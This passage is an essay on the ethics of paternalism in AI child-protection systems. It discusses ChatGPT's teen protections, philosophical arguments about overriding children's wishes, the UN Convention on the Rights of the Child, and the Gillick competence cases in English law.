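# Paternalism and AI Child Protection: Whose Preferences Should the System Enforce?

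## What a child-protection system has to decide

Parents have long used software to limit what their children see on screens. Older tools include web filters that block pages by category or keyword, caps on daily phone use, and monitors that report which apps a child opens. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) explains that chatbots are harder to supervise because they write each answer anew in a private exchange with one child, so a parent has no fixed page or video to block. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an October 2026 review by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, cites a survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot. AI companies have responded by building part of the protection into the AI system itself.

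A *guardian AI* is any AI system that restricts, steers, monitors or reports on a child to protect that child. A child is anyone under 18, and a teenager is a child aged 13 to 17. The definition depends on what the system does, so the same chatbot can be a guardian AI for a 14-year-old and an ordinary assistant for her mother. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, works this way. According to the Institute, it is a set of settings, prompts, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), not a separate app or model. OpenAI switches these on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

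### What a guardian AI does

A child-protection system usually begins by estimating the user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates age from how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the owner has stated. When the estimate is uncertain, the account gets the under-18 experience, and a misclassified adult can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. This default is a value judgement as well as a technical choice, since it treats more adults as teenagers so that fewer teenagers are treated as adults. There is reason to doubt how well OpenAI's system identifies teenagers. The Institute's testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, and none of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even after the testers had told the chatbot that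 they were 13.

Filtering and refusal involve a more obvious judgement. For accounts it believes to be under 18, OpenAI reduces exposure to gore, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2025), says that an adult should get help with a short story that depicts a suicide but a teenager should not. Both could type the same request, so the refusal rests almost entirely on a judgement about what such a conversation does to a younger person.

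A guardian AI can also accept a request and then steer the conversation elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announces a product that can redirect a teenager who seems to be looking for a homework shortcut to Study Mode, which offers guiding questions and steps instead of a finished solution. OpenAI has judged that working through the method is better for the student than getting the answer they want. It enforces this judgement only lightly, since the Institute found a "Show me the answer" option that lets teenagers skip the tutoring. Time limits apply a similar view about rest and study. Parents can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and either a parent or the teenager can set Study Hours, when new chats open in Study Mode.

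Monitoring means using software to check what a child writes for signs of danger, and alerting means telling another person about them. Both commonly depend on a *linked account*, a child's account connected to a parent's so that the parent can change settings or receive alerts. OpenAI sends safety notifications to linked parents in "limited high-risk situations" and said in August 2026 that it was adding notifications about eating disorders. Under Altman's plan of the year before, if a teenager had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. Any alert needs a threshold, and choosing one requires weighing a child's safety against her privacy. Altman says the company ranks safety above both privacy and freedom for teenagers.

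### Four sources of a standard

A classifier can estimate how likely it is that a message concerns extreme dieting, but somebody has to decide whether dieting tips are bad for a 14-year-old, and how bad, and more data about the child will not settle that. The system could use the standards of four parties: the child as she is now, the adult she will become, her parents, and the governments or companies that write rules for children in general.

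A child's *preferences*, meaning what she wants, are easy to confuse with her *interests*, meaning what is good for her whether she wants it or not. Someone deciding on her behalf can try to choose as she would or try to choose what is best for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* distinguishes these two tasks and points out how hard it is to know what someone would choose if she has never yet been capable of choosing. Kalle Grill's survey of the debate, *Paternalism towards Children* (2018), argues that a child has an interest in what is good for her now and another in the good of her future adult self, and that the two may have little to do with each other.

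Parents want to help set the standard for how a chatbot answers their children, not just enforce a general safety rule. Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a set of 12 simulated exchanges, chosen because they looked harmless but still worried some parents. In one, a child asks, "Can I climb on the roof to see the stars better?" The chatbot's reply seemed helpful, but parents called it inappropriate because it subtly undercut a parent's own approach to safety. These parents wanted answers that fitted their family's values as well as prevented harm. The study is decent evidence of what parents want, but it is small and each exchange has only one question and one answer. The researchers interviewed no children, so the study doesn't show whether children would agree with their parents.

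A hypothetical case shows how much the four can differ. Mira is 14 and has a chatbot account linked to her parents'. One evening she asks the chatbot about leaving the family's religion. A week later she asks how to eat much less without anyone noticing.

| Source | Leaving the religion | Eating much less, unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Mira now | Wants a frank answer, and probably wants it kept private | Wants a method and secrecy; her interest in her health points the other way |
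| The adult Mira will become | Unknown: she may be glad she left or glad she stayed | Very probably wishes that someone had stepped in |
| Her parents | May want to know, and to guide her back | Want to know, and want the chatbot to give no method |
| Governments and companies | Company safety lists omit religious doubt; law protects both her freedom and her parents' guidance | Company rules treat disordered eating as high risk |

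On religion, each source supports a different response or none. On eating, all the sources agree except Mira's present preference, which conflicts even with her own interests. The published rules fit this pattern. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) tells the model to take extra care with body image, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, which covers almost all of Mira's message. The list does not include religious doubt. However, the software may fail to act on a standard even when the sources agree on it. When the Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, no alert reached the parent's side. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of conversation on sensitive topics.

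### Whose agent the system is

A designer can also ask whom the system acts for. Most existing parental controls act for the parent. Google's Family Link, for instance, lets a parent turn the Gemini chatbot on or off for a child. The parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed wanted a system that still acted for them but used more judgment. It would explain its refusals, ask about unclear intentions, correct misunderstandings, adapt its language to the child's age, and refer the child to a person when that was wiser.

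The word "guardian" has also been used for an agent that serves the user. A proposal on an online forum about AI safety imagined a "guardian" that would sit between a person and their social media and video feeds, and re-sort the content by the person's longer-term goals instead of the platform's interest in attention. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) later described "Attention Guardians", agents built on language models that would learn a user's values by discussing them with the user, without the behavioural data that current recommender systems rely on. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) reports on a related working tool, DIY-MOD. Users describe a sensitivity, such as a phobia, in conversation, and the tool turns the description into a filter. A slider sets how aggressively the filter alters content. Participants valued the visible marks on altered posts, though some worried,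 half-jokingly, that they were building their own echo chamber.

All of this assumes a user who knows roughly what she values and is entitled to act on it. When a child uses the tool, it is unclear who counts as the user. If it is Mira, because she is the one typing, she could tell her guardian to hide every post that warns about undereating, and a faithful agent would comply. If it is the parent who installed the software, the guardian could remove every account by a person who has left the family's religion, and Mira might never learn that such people exist. The forum proposal would have the guardian serve her longer-term goals, but this helps only partly, because at 14 she has yet to form some of them.

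In the remaining design, the system is the provider's agent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the model follows the company's written specification and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Parents have no separate rank in this chain and influence the system through account settings.

Real products mix the three designs. In ChatGPT, the provider sets the framework, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parents of linked teenagers can switch off the additional content protections, which the teenagers cannot change. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents cannot read the conversations, and either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. So whose agent the system is can differ between content, the privacy of the chat and the link itself.

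### Paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person, against or regardless of their will, for their own good. Grill derives the idea from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which holds that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to exercise power over them. Grill divides paternalism into an interference, a disregard for the person's will, and a benevolent reason. Each component helps classify the acts of a guardian AI.

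Coercion and deception clearly count as interference, but the term's scope is disputed. Grill reports that most authors now also include acts such as withholding information, so a refusal or a silent filter could also count. Steering is harder to classify. Mill exempted argument and persuasion, even when unwanted, while some recent philosophers think that rational persuasion can be paternalistic too. There is a similar dispute over *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented but not the options themselves. Study Mode as a default setting is close to a nudge, particularly when the user can get the answer with one tap.

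Some philosophers say that interference disregards a person's will only if it goes against what the person wants; others say it is enough that the interferer acts without regard to what the person wants. Only the second, weaker condition, which the definition above includes, covers a child who never notices a filter and so never objects to it. Interference is not paternalistic if the person gives sufficiently free and informed consent. A teenager who sets her own Study Hours has made a commitment to herself. If her father sets the same hours over her protest, he acts paternalistically, even though the software works the same way in both cases.

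The benevolent reason must aim at the good of the person interfered with. It need not involve values foreign to the child, since forcing people to do what they themselves think best for them is still paternalism. Mira's parents act paternalistically if they block her question about religion because they believe that faith will make her life better, but they are only using power over her if they block it to spare themselves embarrassment in front of their relatives. The philosopher Harry Brighouse, whom Bagattini discusses at length in *Leave them kids alone?* (2025), draws the same line. He holds that the adult in charge must follow a good-faith understanding of the child's interests and set aside his or her own. One act can also have two reasons. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. Such an alert may protect other people,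 but the company presents it as a response to situations in which the teenager may need urgent adult support.

*Soft paternalism* interferes with choices that are not really voluntary, and *hard paternalism* with voluntary ones. The distinction comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought a substantially nonvoluntary choice is hardly the person's own. According to Grill's summary, Feinberg named five things that can make a choice less voluntary: a lack of basic competence, coercion, subtle manipulation, ignorance or mistake, and temporarily distorting circumstances such as fatigue or drugs. Being young is not on the list, so Grill rejects the common assumption that all paternalism toward children is soft. The test compares a choice with the person's own undistorted state, so a child's choice can be rash or eccentric by adult standards and still be her own.

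Mira's two questions could fall on either side of this line. She might have thought about her religion for a year, or she might have typed the question in a rage after a quarrel at dinner. Her wish to eat less might come from an illness that distorts her judgement, or from a calm, well-informed plan. A chatbot can rarely tell which is the case from a single message, and knowing would still not settle whether overriding her is justified.

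### What the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) is the natural source of an agreed standard. Most countries have ratified it, though the United States has not. Its obligations fall on states, but four of its articles are directly relevant to a guardian AI's work.

- Article 3 makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children by welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures.
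- Article 5 obliges states to respect the responsibilities, rights and duties of parents to direct and guide the child in exercising her rights, in a manner consistent with her "evolving capacities". CRIN's *Article 5 parental guidance and child's evolving capacities*, a short commentary, reads the phrase as a principle of gradual transfer: the more competent children become, the more they should exercise their rights themselves.
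- Article 12 gives every child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her, and requires adults to give those views due weight in accordance with her age and maturity.
- Article 16 protects the child from arbitrary or unlawful interference with her privacy, family, home or correspondence.

These articles loosely match the sources of a standard, with Article 5 corresponding to parents and Articles 12 and 16 to the child as she is now. The Convention does not rank these overlapping rights or provide a procedure for resolving conflicts between them, which Bagattini regards as a basic limitation. In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the Convention issued guidance on the digital environment, General Comment No. 25. Bagattini finds that it does not solve the problem, because it never explains when protection may override privacy, or how much a child's view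 should count against an adult's judgement of her welfare. He grants that people settle such conflicts in practice. In one UNICEF project on refugee children, committees that included psychologists and social workers weighed the competing articles, but he considers the result a compromise for that case, not a general solution.

The wording supports him. The reader must weigh something under "due weight" and "evolving capacities", but neither phrase specifies how much weight to give it. The drafters used firmer wording when they wanted to. Article 21 makes the child's best interests "the paramount consideration" in adoption, whereas Article 3 makes them only "a primary consideration", which leaves room for others.

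Mira's question about religion falls into this gap. Article 14 requires states to respect both her freedom of thought, conscience and religion and her parents' right to direct her in exercising that freedom, again in line with her evolving capacities. Her question about food creates less conflict because Article 24 adds a right to the highest attainable standard of health. Even there, the Convention leaves open whether a message to her parents would be an "arbitrary" interference with her correspondence, so whoever writes the alert rule has to decide.

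## When it is justified to override a child's wishes

Anyone who writes a rule for refusals or alerts needs to decide when an adult may override what a child wants. Most people would object to software that stopped a 30-year-old from reading about another religion or starting a diet, but many of them would install the same software for a 9-year-old. Philosophers who defend this difference usually point to something children lack, but they disagree about what it is, and their answers can justify different amounts of interference.

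### Mill's exception for children

The usual starting point is the exception for children in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill limits his principle against paternalism to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and leaves the law to fix the age. He writes that those who still need others to take care of them must be protected from their own actions as well as from outside injury. He also gives a more general criterion, that compulsion for people's own good stops being acceptable once "conviction or persuasion" can guide them. This criterion would exempt some children below the legal age, since argument can persuade plenty of 12-year-olds. Mill also used it to defend despotism over peoples he called barbarians, which is a reason for caution whenever the people who would hold the power also judge who is ready for freedom.

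In *On Liberty*, Mill says that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the fall is possible but not certain, others should only warn him and leave the choice to him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. A delirious man usually recovers and can then decide for himself, but childhood lasts for years, and Mill does not explain why all of it should be treated like delirium.

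### Whether a child's choices are her own

Tamar Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), tries to supply the missing explanation. She gives the example of a father who lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas, but makes her wear something warmer if she picks a thin pair on a cold night and he can't talk her out of it. If he did this to his wife, she would complain that he was treating her like a child. Schapiro thinks adults regard children as persons but not yet as full ones, and that this attitude needs to be justified as a general practice. Showing that one bedtime decision turned out well would not be enough.

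One possible justification for overriding a child's wishes is that children choose badly. Schapiro calls this the proficiency argument and thinks it cannot satisfy a consistent liberal, because adults who choose badly keep the right to do so. An injured man may refuse treatment that would save his life, and a woman who cannot read may decline lessons. If poor judgement does not cancel their right to refuse, it is hard to see why it should cancel a child's. Schapiro's alternative, the attributability argument, is that children's choices, good or bad, are not yet fully their own.

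Schapiro's model is a friend with severe depression who, during an episode, decides to leave a job she normally enjoys. To justify stopping her, perhaps by a trick, someone has to claim that the illness has taken over her deliberation, so that the decision does not represent her. It is not enough that leaving is unwise. Schapiro compares this to property. A person can cause an action without being its author, just as she can hold an object without owning it. Following Kant, Schapiro holds that an author can step back from an impulse and accept or reject it on principles she has made her own. A child is still forming those principles. In an earlier article (1999), Schapiro said that a child has no unified perspective that counts as her will. PLATO's *What is a child*, a short summary of that article, explains that children develop such a perspective partly through play, by trying out different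 selves.

The argument also limits what adults may do. Since an adult's rule is also foreign to the child, Schapiro thinks adults must earn their authority by protecting her interests and helping her learn to govern herself. As far as possible, they must also give principled reasons that the child could later adopt as her own. A filter that blocks a page without explanation would fail to do this. Within these limits, proficiency can decide details such as whether a 16-year-old may drive, which depends on how likely he is to crash.

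The main difficulty is that many adults may not meet Schapiro's standard either. *Children's Capacities and Paternalism* (Godwin, 2020, *Journal of Ethics*) cites a 20-year study of moral reasoning by Colby and Kohlberg. The researchers dropped their highest, Kantian-influenced stage because none of their subjects reached it, and fewer than 10% reached the stage below. Few adults qualify if authorship of one's actions requires reflectively chosen principles, but even the youngest children in the study qualify if it only requires giving reasons for moral judgements.

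Schapiro admits that nobody fully achieves Kantian autonomy, but she refuses to treat childhood as a matter of degree because that would conflict with the intuition that adults must raise children whether or not the children like it. Godwin suspects that Schapiro has worked out what children would have to be like for this practice to make sense, without showing that they are like that. The suspicion is well founded for teenagers, who often have stable commitments and can defend them. Schapiro's description is much more plausible for a two-year-old. Another problem, according to *On the Complementarity of the Ages of Life*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, is that her view implies it would be desirable to become an adult instantly, which is hard to believe if childhood has goods of its own.

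### A voice without the final say

Brighouse, in *How Should Children Be Heard?* (2003), defends adult authority by appeal to welfare, without relying on Kant's ethics. He distinguishes two ways to treat a person's view of her own interests. An *authoritative* view settles what her interests are for the purpose of the decision. A shopkeeper, for example, has no standing to make a customer reconsider buying a bottle of water. A person whose view is authoritative may still not get her way, as when a voter is on the losing side. Others must hear and consider a *consultative* view, but they may decide against it even if nobody else's interests are at stake. Brighouse thinks a child's view should be consultative when her fundamental interests are at stake.

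Brighouse separates interests in welfare, such as food, shelter and health care, from interests in agency, meaning acting on one's own judgement. Adults may refuse an operation that would help them, partly because they are usually the best judges of their own interests and partly because their lives go better when they identify with what they are doing. Children are dependent on others and vulnerable to others' decisions, but they can grow into adults who are neither. He argues that giving young children the final say would endanger both their present welfare and the abilities they will need to run their own lives.

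Finding out what a child wants is only the adult's first step. Brighouse mentions a British survey in which children aged 7 to 14 in a deprived area ranked measures that might improve their lives. They put safe, clean parks and an end to bullying near the top, and more teachers and smaller classes last. He concludes that the list was useful to policymakers but should not have bound them. This is reasonable for public policy, where children lack information about causes. The survey is weaker evidence about private matters, where a child may know more than any adult about what is troubling her.

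A right to religious freedom can mean a right to help in developing the intellectual and emotional resources for judging religious matters, or a right to be the final judge. Brighouse gives children only the right to help, because young children's religious commitments, he says, almost always reflect those of their parents or other authority figures, so a right to choose would in practice hand power to the parents. Mira needs honest answers to her questions if she is to learn to judge religious claims for herself, so Brighouse's paternalism counts in favour of answering her.

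David Archard and Marit Skivenes accept that a child's view does not settle the matter but think that Brighouse undervalues it. In *Balancing a Child's Best Interests and a Child's Views*, they argue that a child who can express a view has a fundamental right to do so and to take part in decisions that affect her. If they are right, adults must listen to her even when they already know everything she could tell them. A guardian AI would likewise have to ask Mira for her view even if it could predict her answer very accurately.

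### The cost of overriding a child

A child whom adults only have to consult still loses something when they overrule her. Grill argues that from about the age of seven, most children have a will that works much like a normal adult's. He cites research in which seven-year-olds could process information and use it independently, a kind of evidence that matters more for setting age limits. He also thinks philosophers have exaggerated how coherent adults are. Behavioural psychology suggests that adults often lack settled preferences and fail to act on the ones they have. Grill concludes that if an adult's inconsistent will deserves respect, a child's inconsistency is not a good reason to ignore hers. Some philosophers conclude instead that adults deserve less freedom than they now have.

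Grill imagines an adult who is unreflective, absorbed in one interest after another, and unaware that his choices shape who he becomes. Few people would think that others may therefore disregard what this man wants. Grill concludes that a child's lack of a life plan does not by itself permit adults to disregard what she wants either.

Grill still thinks many acts of interference with children are justified, but that each needs its own justification, even when that is easy to give. He grants that children are often short-sighted and that strong feelings, sometimes experienced for the first time, easily overwhelm adolescents. Interfering with them may therefore prevent more harm. It may also do less harm, because people without long-term plans have none to disrupt, and because children are more used to control and less stigmatised by it. Grill notes, however, that being used to control can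 also be a result of oppression. All these differences shrink as a child grows up.

This fits experience better than the idea that a child has no will to violate. Schroeder (2020) observes in *Treating like a child* that being treated like a child often offends even children's dignity. He says his four-year-old dislikes it, especially when a sister does it.

### Whether childhood itself matters

Godwin examines the common belief that being a child can be enough to make paternalism permissible. People explain this double standard by saying that children lack capacities that ordinary adults have. A capacity here is the ability to make or carry out a particular decision, not legal permission to make it. Godwin argues that this explanation undermines the belief, because if capacities are what matter, adults and children who lack the same capacity should get the same treatment.

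Her definitions are narrower than those used so far. By paternalism she means benevolent force or coercion, which excludes nudges, and by children she means minors who can already express specific preferences in sentences, which excludes infants. Her minimum condition for paternalism is a "paternalistic calculus", in which the benefits to the person must outweigh the setbacks to that person's interests. Those setbacks include humiliation and loss of liberty. Since a benefit that the person would have obtained anyway does not count, the condition amounts to this:

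*(good with the interference − good without it) > cost of the interference to the person*

Capacities affect the second term. *Decision-making capacities* allow someone to reach a beneficial decision, and *executive capacities* allow her to carry it out. Godwin imagines an official in a town where three people will develop type 2 diabetes if they keep eating so much sugar. The official can order a person to agree to a new diet, or add them to a list of customers to whom shops may not sell sugary food.

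| Townsperson | Situation | Order to agree to a diet | Ban on buying sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses to believe that diet affects diabetes, despite the evidence | May benefit A overall | May benefit A overall |
| B | Agrees to change but cannot resist sugar | Pointless, since B has already decided | May benefit B overall |
| C | Agrees to change and does so | Humiliates C for no gain | Humiliates C for no gain |

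The example shows that a person's capacity depends on the particular problem they face. B can judge the evidence as well as C can, so anyone who forces a decision on B has misunderstood what is wrong. Paternalism is justified less often for adults because they are in C's position more often than children are. But this does not explain why an adult in A's position should be safe from interference when a child in the same position is not.

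Godwin's hardest case concerns two patients, aged 12 and 42, with identical foot infections. Each has a 50% chance of survival with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance with amputation. Both understand the numbers, what death means and how normal life with a prosthetic foot can be, and neither has unusual athletic or professional reasons to keep the foot. Both refuse the amputation. The physician tells the 42-year-old that this is a poor choice but his to make, and tells the 12-year-old that she need not respect a child's choice. If the 12-year-old asks why, the physician cannot answer that adults choose better, because this adult made the same choice. The 42-year-old may be better at running a business or keeping a job, but those abilities did not improve this decision.

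Godwin argues that adults cannot justify overriding children's wishes just by saying that children are worse on average at planning, resisting impulses and forming settled aims. She says the same reasoning would let any unusually capable group control ordinary adults, unless someone can explain why the important threshold lies at the age of majority. She also doubts that settled aims are a mark of adulthood. In a 2009 Pew survey, about half of Americans had changed religion, and more of them had done so as adults than as minors. This is some reason not to dismiss Mira's doubts as a teenager's phase.

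Another response is that age is a practical substitute for testing everyone. Godwin answers that people often have better information than age, such as a person's history of drinking or refusing treatment, and still use it only against children. Governments also assess individuals when they think it worth the trouble, as in driving tests and hearings on whether an adult needs a legal guardian.

She concludes that much of the harm in paternalism is the anguish and humiliation of having one's will overridden, which children can also feel. People who accept the double standard may give too little weight to children's humiliation, or too much to their welfare, compared with adults'.

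### What a defender of the ordinary view can answer

Godwin's argument proves that age alone does not make coercion acceptable, but not that the 12-year-old should keep the foot. Overriding both patients would also be consistent, and Godwin allows some paternalism towards adults, such as taking a gun from someone about to act on a suicidal impulse. A defender of the ordinary view therefore needs a reason other than age for treating the two patients differently.

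Schapiro would object to judging the practice by a single case. She holds that adult authority rests on a difference in status, and that proficiency matters only once that difference is in place. This reply depends entirely on whether the 12-year-old's refusal is his own. In Godwin's description, he appears to have reasoned as carefully as the adult.

Brighouse has a better reply, based on who else could decide. He thinks people should control a matter when they protect their own interests in it better than any workable alternative would. Parents usually know a young child well and can act for her. They may know their 42-year-old son just as well, but no comparable arrangement lets them run his life, and creating one would bring its own dangers. This supports generally treating children and adults differently, even where their abilities overlap. It helps less in the hospital case, where the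 physician could impose one amputation as easily as the other.

A defender can also question Godwin's preference for individual assessment. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that general laws carry less risk of stigma than judgements about particular people, because they make less fine distinctions. A 15-year-old learns nothing about herself from an age limit, but she might from failing a competence test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that tests for rights would be costly, open to bias and corruption, and hard to agree on. These are good reasons for the law to keep age limits, but they apply less to a chatbot, which already responds to each user individually and can take account of what a child has written without declaring whether she is competent.

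The remaining reply comes from Grill's account of the harms and benefits of interference. If interference prevents more harm to a child than to an adult and hurts her less, it will be justified more often, even by Godwin's calculus. This is probably the best defence of ordinary practice, but it justifies only a difference of degree between children and adults, which shrinks as the child grows older, and it requires somebody to weigh the harm of interfering each time.

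### Liberationists and Taking Children Seriously

In the 1970s and 1980s, John Holt, Richard Farson and Howard Cohen accepted Godwin's premise of equality and argued that children should have all the rights adults have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them *liberationists* and notes that some seem to make an exception for infants. Liberationists deny that any capacity neatly separates adults from children. Some also argue that treating children as incapable can make them so, because children don't learn to choose if they never get to.

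The philosopher Laura Purdy objects that children need discipline to become self-controlled adults and acquire the traits that make adult freedom worth having, so granting them full liberty now would harm them later. A liberationist can answer that people also learn self-control by making decisions and living with the results. Both claims are plausible, and Brighouse combines them by arguing that adults should let children practise choosing when the risks are limited. This greatly weakens the charge that incapacity is self-confirming, but only if adults allow the practice.

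Cohen argues that children could make up for their incapacity by borrowing the capacities of others. Adults who do not understand a contract hire a lawyer, and a child could likewise rely on an adviser who explains her options. The encyclopedia objects that if the child must follow the advice, the adviser is a paternalist. If she may ignore it, she still depends on her own judgement, and if she can tell good advice from bad, she did not need it. But people can need advice and still be able to judge it. Many patients can recognise a sensible explanation from a doctor that they could not have produced themselves. A chatbot that gives a teenager clear, honest information comes close to Cohen's adviser, and for some decisions it may be all she needs. It will not help a child in B's position, who already agrees with the advice but cannot follow it.

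Another objection, from Onora O'Neill, is that childhood is not like the permanent oppression of a social group, because everyone grows out of it. This difference is real, but a restriction on a 14-year-old can last for years, and its eventual end does not make up for what she loses in the meantime.

Taking Children Seriously, a parenting philosophy that opposes coercing children, puts the child's values at the centre. In *Whose values matter?*, a short post that he calls partly tentative, Starr (1994) allows coercion only to defend oneself or someone else, and only as much as the threat requires. Anyone defending someone else must go by the values of the person being defended. When parents want to protect a child from something she considers good, Starr would presume in favour of her values. His rule would still let a parent pull a toddler out of the road, since the toddler does not want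 to be hurt, which is the same reasoning as in Mill's bridge example.

The rule has a problem when the child's values may themselves be part of the danger. A girl with an eating disorder may sincerely value being thin above her health, and by that standard anyone who interferes is the threat. Starr could reply that he offers only a presumption, and that the girl also values her friends, her sport and staying alive. This is a good reply if she does hold those other values, but someone must then decide which of her values to enforce, and to do that they must judge whether illness has distorted the others. The presumption therefore requires some account of capacity. It still places the burden of proof on the person who wants to interfere, as Grill's argument does.

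### A test for any interference

Taken together, these arguments support four conditions for interfering with a child for her own good:

- **Real benefit.** The interference must leave her better off than she would be without it, by a standard that someone can defend to her.
- **Incapacity in this decision.** She must be unable to make or carry out this particular decision, whatever her abilities elsewhere.
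- **No milder means.** Information, questions, persuasion or an offer of help would not work, or would come too late.
- **Cost counted.** The benefit must outweigh what she loses, including liberty, privacy, dignity and trust.

Adults should not infer incapacity from their disapproval of a child's choice. If they did, they would find it whenever they disagreed with her, and both of Godwin's patients would be judged incapable. Better evidence is whether the child understands the facts, can explain what matters to her, and would stand by the choice when calm. Adults often cannot be certain of this, but Godwin accepts interference when the stakes are high, the imposition is small, and there is good reason to doubt that an act reflects a considered judgement.

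A chatbot can answer Mira, ask her what is going on, refuse part of a request, or alert her parents, and the conditions apply to each of these acts separately. A refusal involves no force, so it falls outside Godwin's definition of paternalism. But it can still be paternalistic in the broader sense, so it needs a reason.

Her question about leaving the family's religion gives little ground for interfering. Nobody can show that staying would be better for her, and keeping her ignorant would work against her interest in learning to judge such matters. She may be angry tonight, but the chatbot is only deciding whether to answer a question, and a 14-year-old can usually understand an honest answer. If her anger is a concern, the chatbot can explain why people stay as well as why they leave, and suggest that she wait before announcing anything. An alert would expose a private matter of conscience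 and might start the quarrel she was trying to avoid. Neither refusing nor alerting passes the test unless she reveals a separate danger, such as a plan to run away that night with a stranger.

Her request for a way to eat much less without anyone noticing is different. The possible harm is serious, and her wish for secrecy is some evidence of a problem, though a single message does not prove that she is ill. Refusing to supply a method would do her little harm, but refusal alone may not help much because she can look elsewhere. The chatbot should therefore explain the refusal and ask how she has been eating. If she has a false belief about dieting, accurate information may be enough. If she wants to eat normally but can't, she is closer to B and needs practical help more than another argument.

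Alerting Mira's parents requires more evidence, since it reduces her privacy and may make her less willing to confide again. If there is time, the chatbot should first encourage her to tell an adult herself. If she says that she has been fainting or has not eaten for days, waiting could be dangerous, and the alert is justified even if she objects. Most of this reasoning would also apply to a 30-year-old who sent the same message. A company that withholds the method from Mira but gives it to an adult who shows the same signs needs a reason other than her age.

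## Age limits and tests of capacity

Most rules about children use age because a date of birth is much easier to check than a child's understanding. A fixed age limit gives everyone below it one status and everyone above it another, while a test of capacity depends on whether a particular child can make a particular decision. Age determines who gets ChatGPT's teenage version, however mature the user is. English medical law has used a test of capacity for children since 1985. Before adopting it, the judges had to answer the argument for a fixed age.

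### The Gillick case

In December 1980 the government department responsible for the National Health Service issued guidance on contraception for girls under 16. Doctors were to try to persuade a girl to involve her parents, and to assume that advising her without their consent would be "most unusual", but in exceptional cases the decision was the doctor's. Victoria Gillick, who by the time of the case had five daughters under 16, wrote to her local health authority forbidding its staff to give them contraceptive or abortion advice or treatment without her consent. When the authority replied that this was a matter for a doctor's clinical judgement, she sued. She lost at trial, won in the Court of Appeal, and lost again in the House of Lords by three votes to two (*Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another*, 1985).

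The Court of Appeal had preferred a fixed age. Lord Justice Parker reasoned that parents must have a right of control from birth to a set age, since otherwise somebody would have to judge, for each child and each matter, whether the child understood enough to decide responsibly. He found that prospect "singularly unattractive and impracticable". Lord Fraser, in the majority, answered that children do not ordinarily move suddenly from complete control to independence, and that most wise parents relax their control gradually, at a pace that depends on the child. He thought it close to absurd to hold that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set. He also endorsed an earlier judge's description of parental authority as a "dwindling right" that starts with control and ends with little more than advice.

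Lord Scarman's rule in the case, as summarised in teaching notes from Oxford University Press, was that a child's capacity to make a decision depends on sufficient understanding and intelligence, and that judges should not fix an age for it. Doctors call a child who meets this test *Gillick competent*. MDU's *Gillick competence*, guidance from a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, explains that the test applies to each decision separately and extends to other medical treatment. A 13-year-old could therefore be competent to accept a vaccination but not a heart operation.

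Lord Fraser's own version is more cautious. He would let a doctor give a girl under 16 contraceptive advice or treatment without her parents' knowledge if the doctor was satisfied of five things:

1. She will understand the advice.
2. The doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents, or to let him tell them.
3. She is very likely to have sex with or without contraception.
4. Her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without the advice or treatment.
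5. Her best interests require the doctor to act without parental consent.

Only the first condition concerns capacity. The others concern what will happen if the doctor does nothing, so the doctor could still refuse a prescription to a girl who understands everything. A chatbot could use the same conditions to decide whether to help a teenager in private. A 15-year-old who asks how to avoid pregnancy could easily meet all five. Mira's request for a way to secretly eat much less fails the fourth, because going without the method would not harm her.

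Lord Fraser also accepted the department's argument that girls who could not rely on confidentiality might not seek advice, and would then face pregnancy or infection without help. He did not think courts could handle these cases instead, because a hearing would reveal to the parents what the girl wanted to keep private.

### Why a competent refusal is not final

A Gillick-competent child can accept treatment, but later courts narrowed her power to refuse it. In two cases in the early 1990s, about girls of 15 and 16, the Court of Appeal held that a competent child's refusal could be overridden in her best interests. The Independent's *Court can order medical treatment for minor* reports the second case, from 1992, in which the court allowed a specialist hospital to treat a girl with anorexia without her consent because irreversible harm to her health was imminent. The court added that people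 with parental responsibility, as well as courts, could consent to treatment that a child had refused.

Recent cases about blood transfusions have kept this rule. In *Re X (A Child) (No 2)* (2021), summarised by Mental Health Law Online, a hospital trust wanted a two-year order covering repeated transfusions. The girl argued that she alone had the right to decide, but the judge held that no child has an absolute right to accept or refuse treatment, even if she is Gillick competent or over 16.

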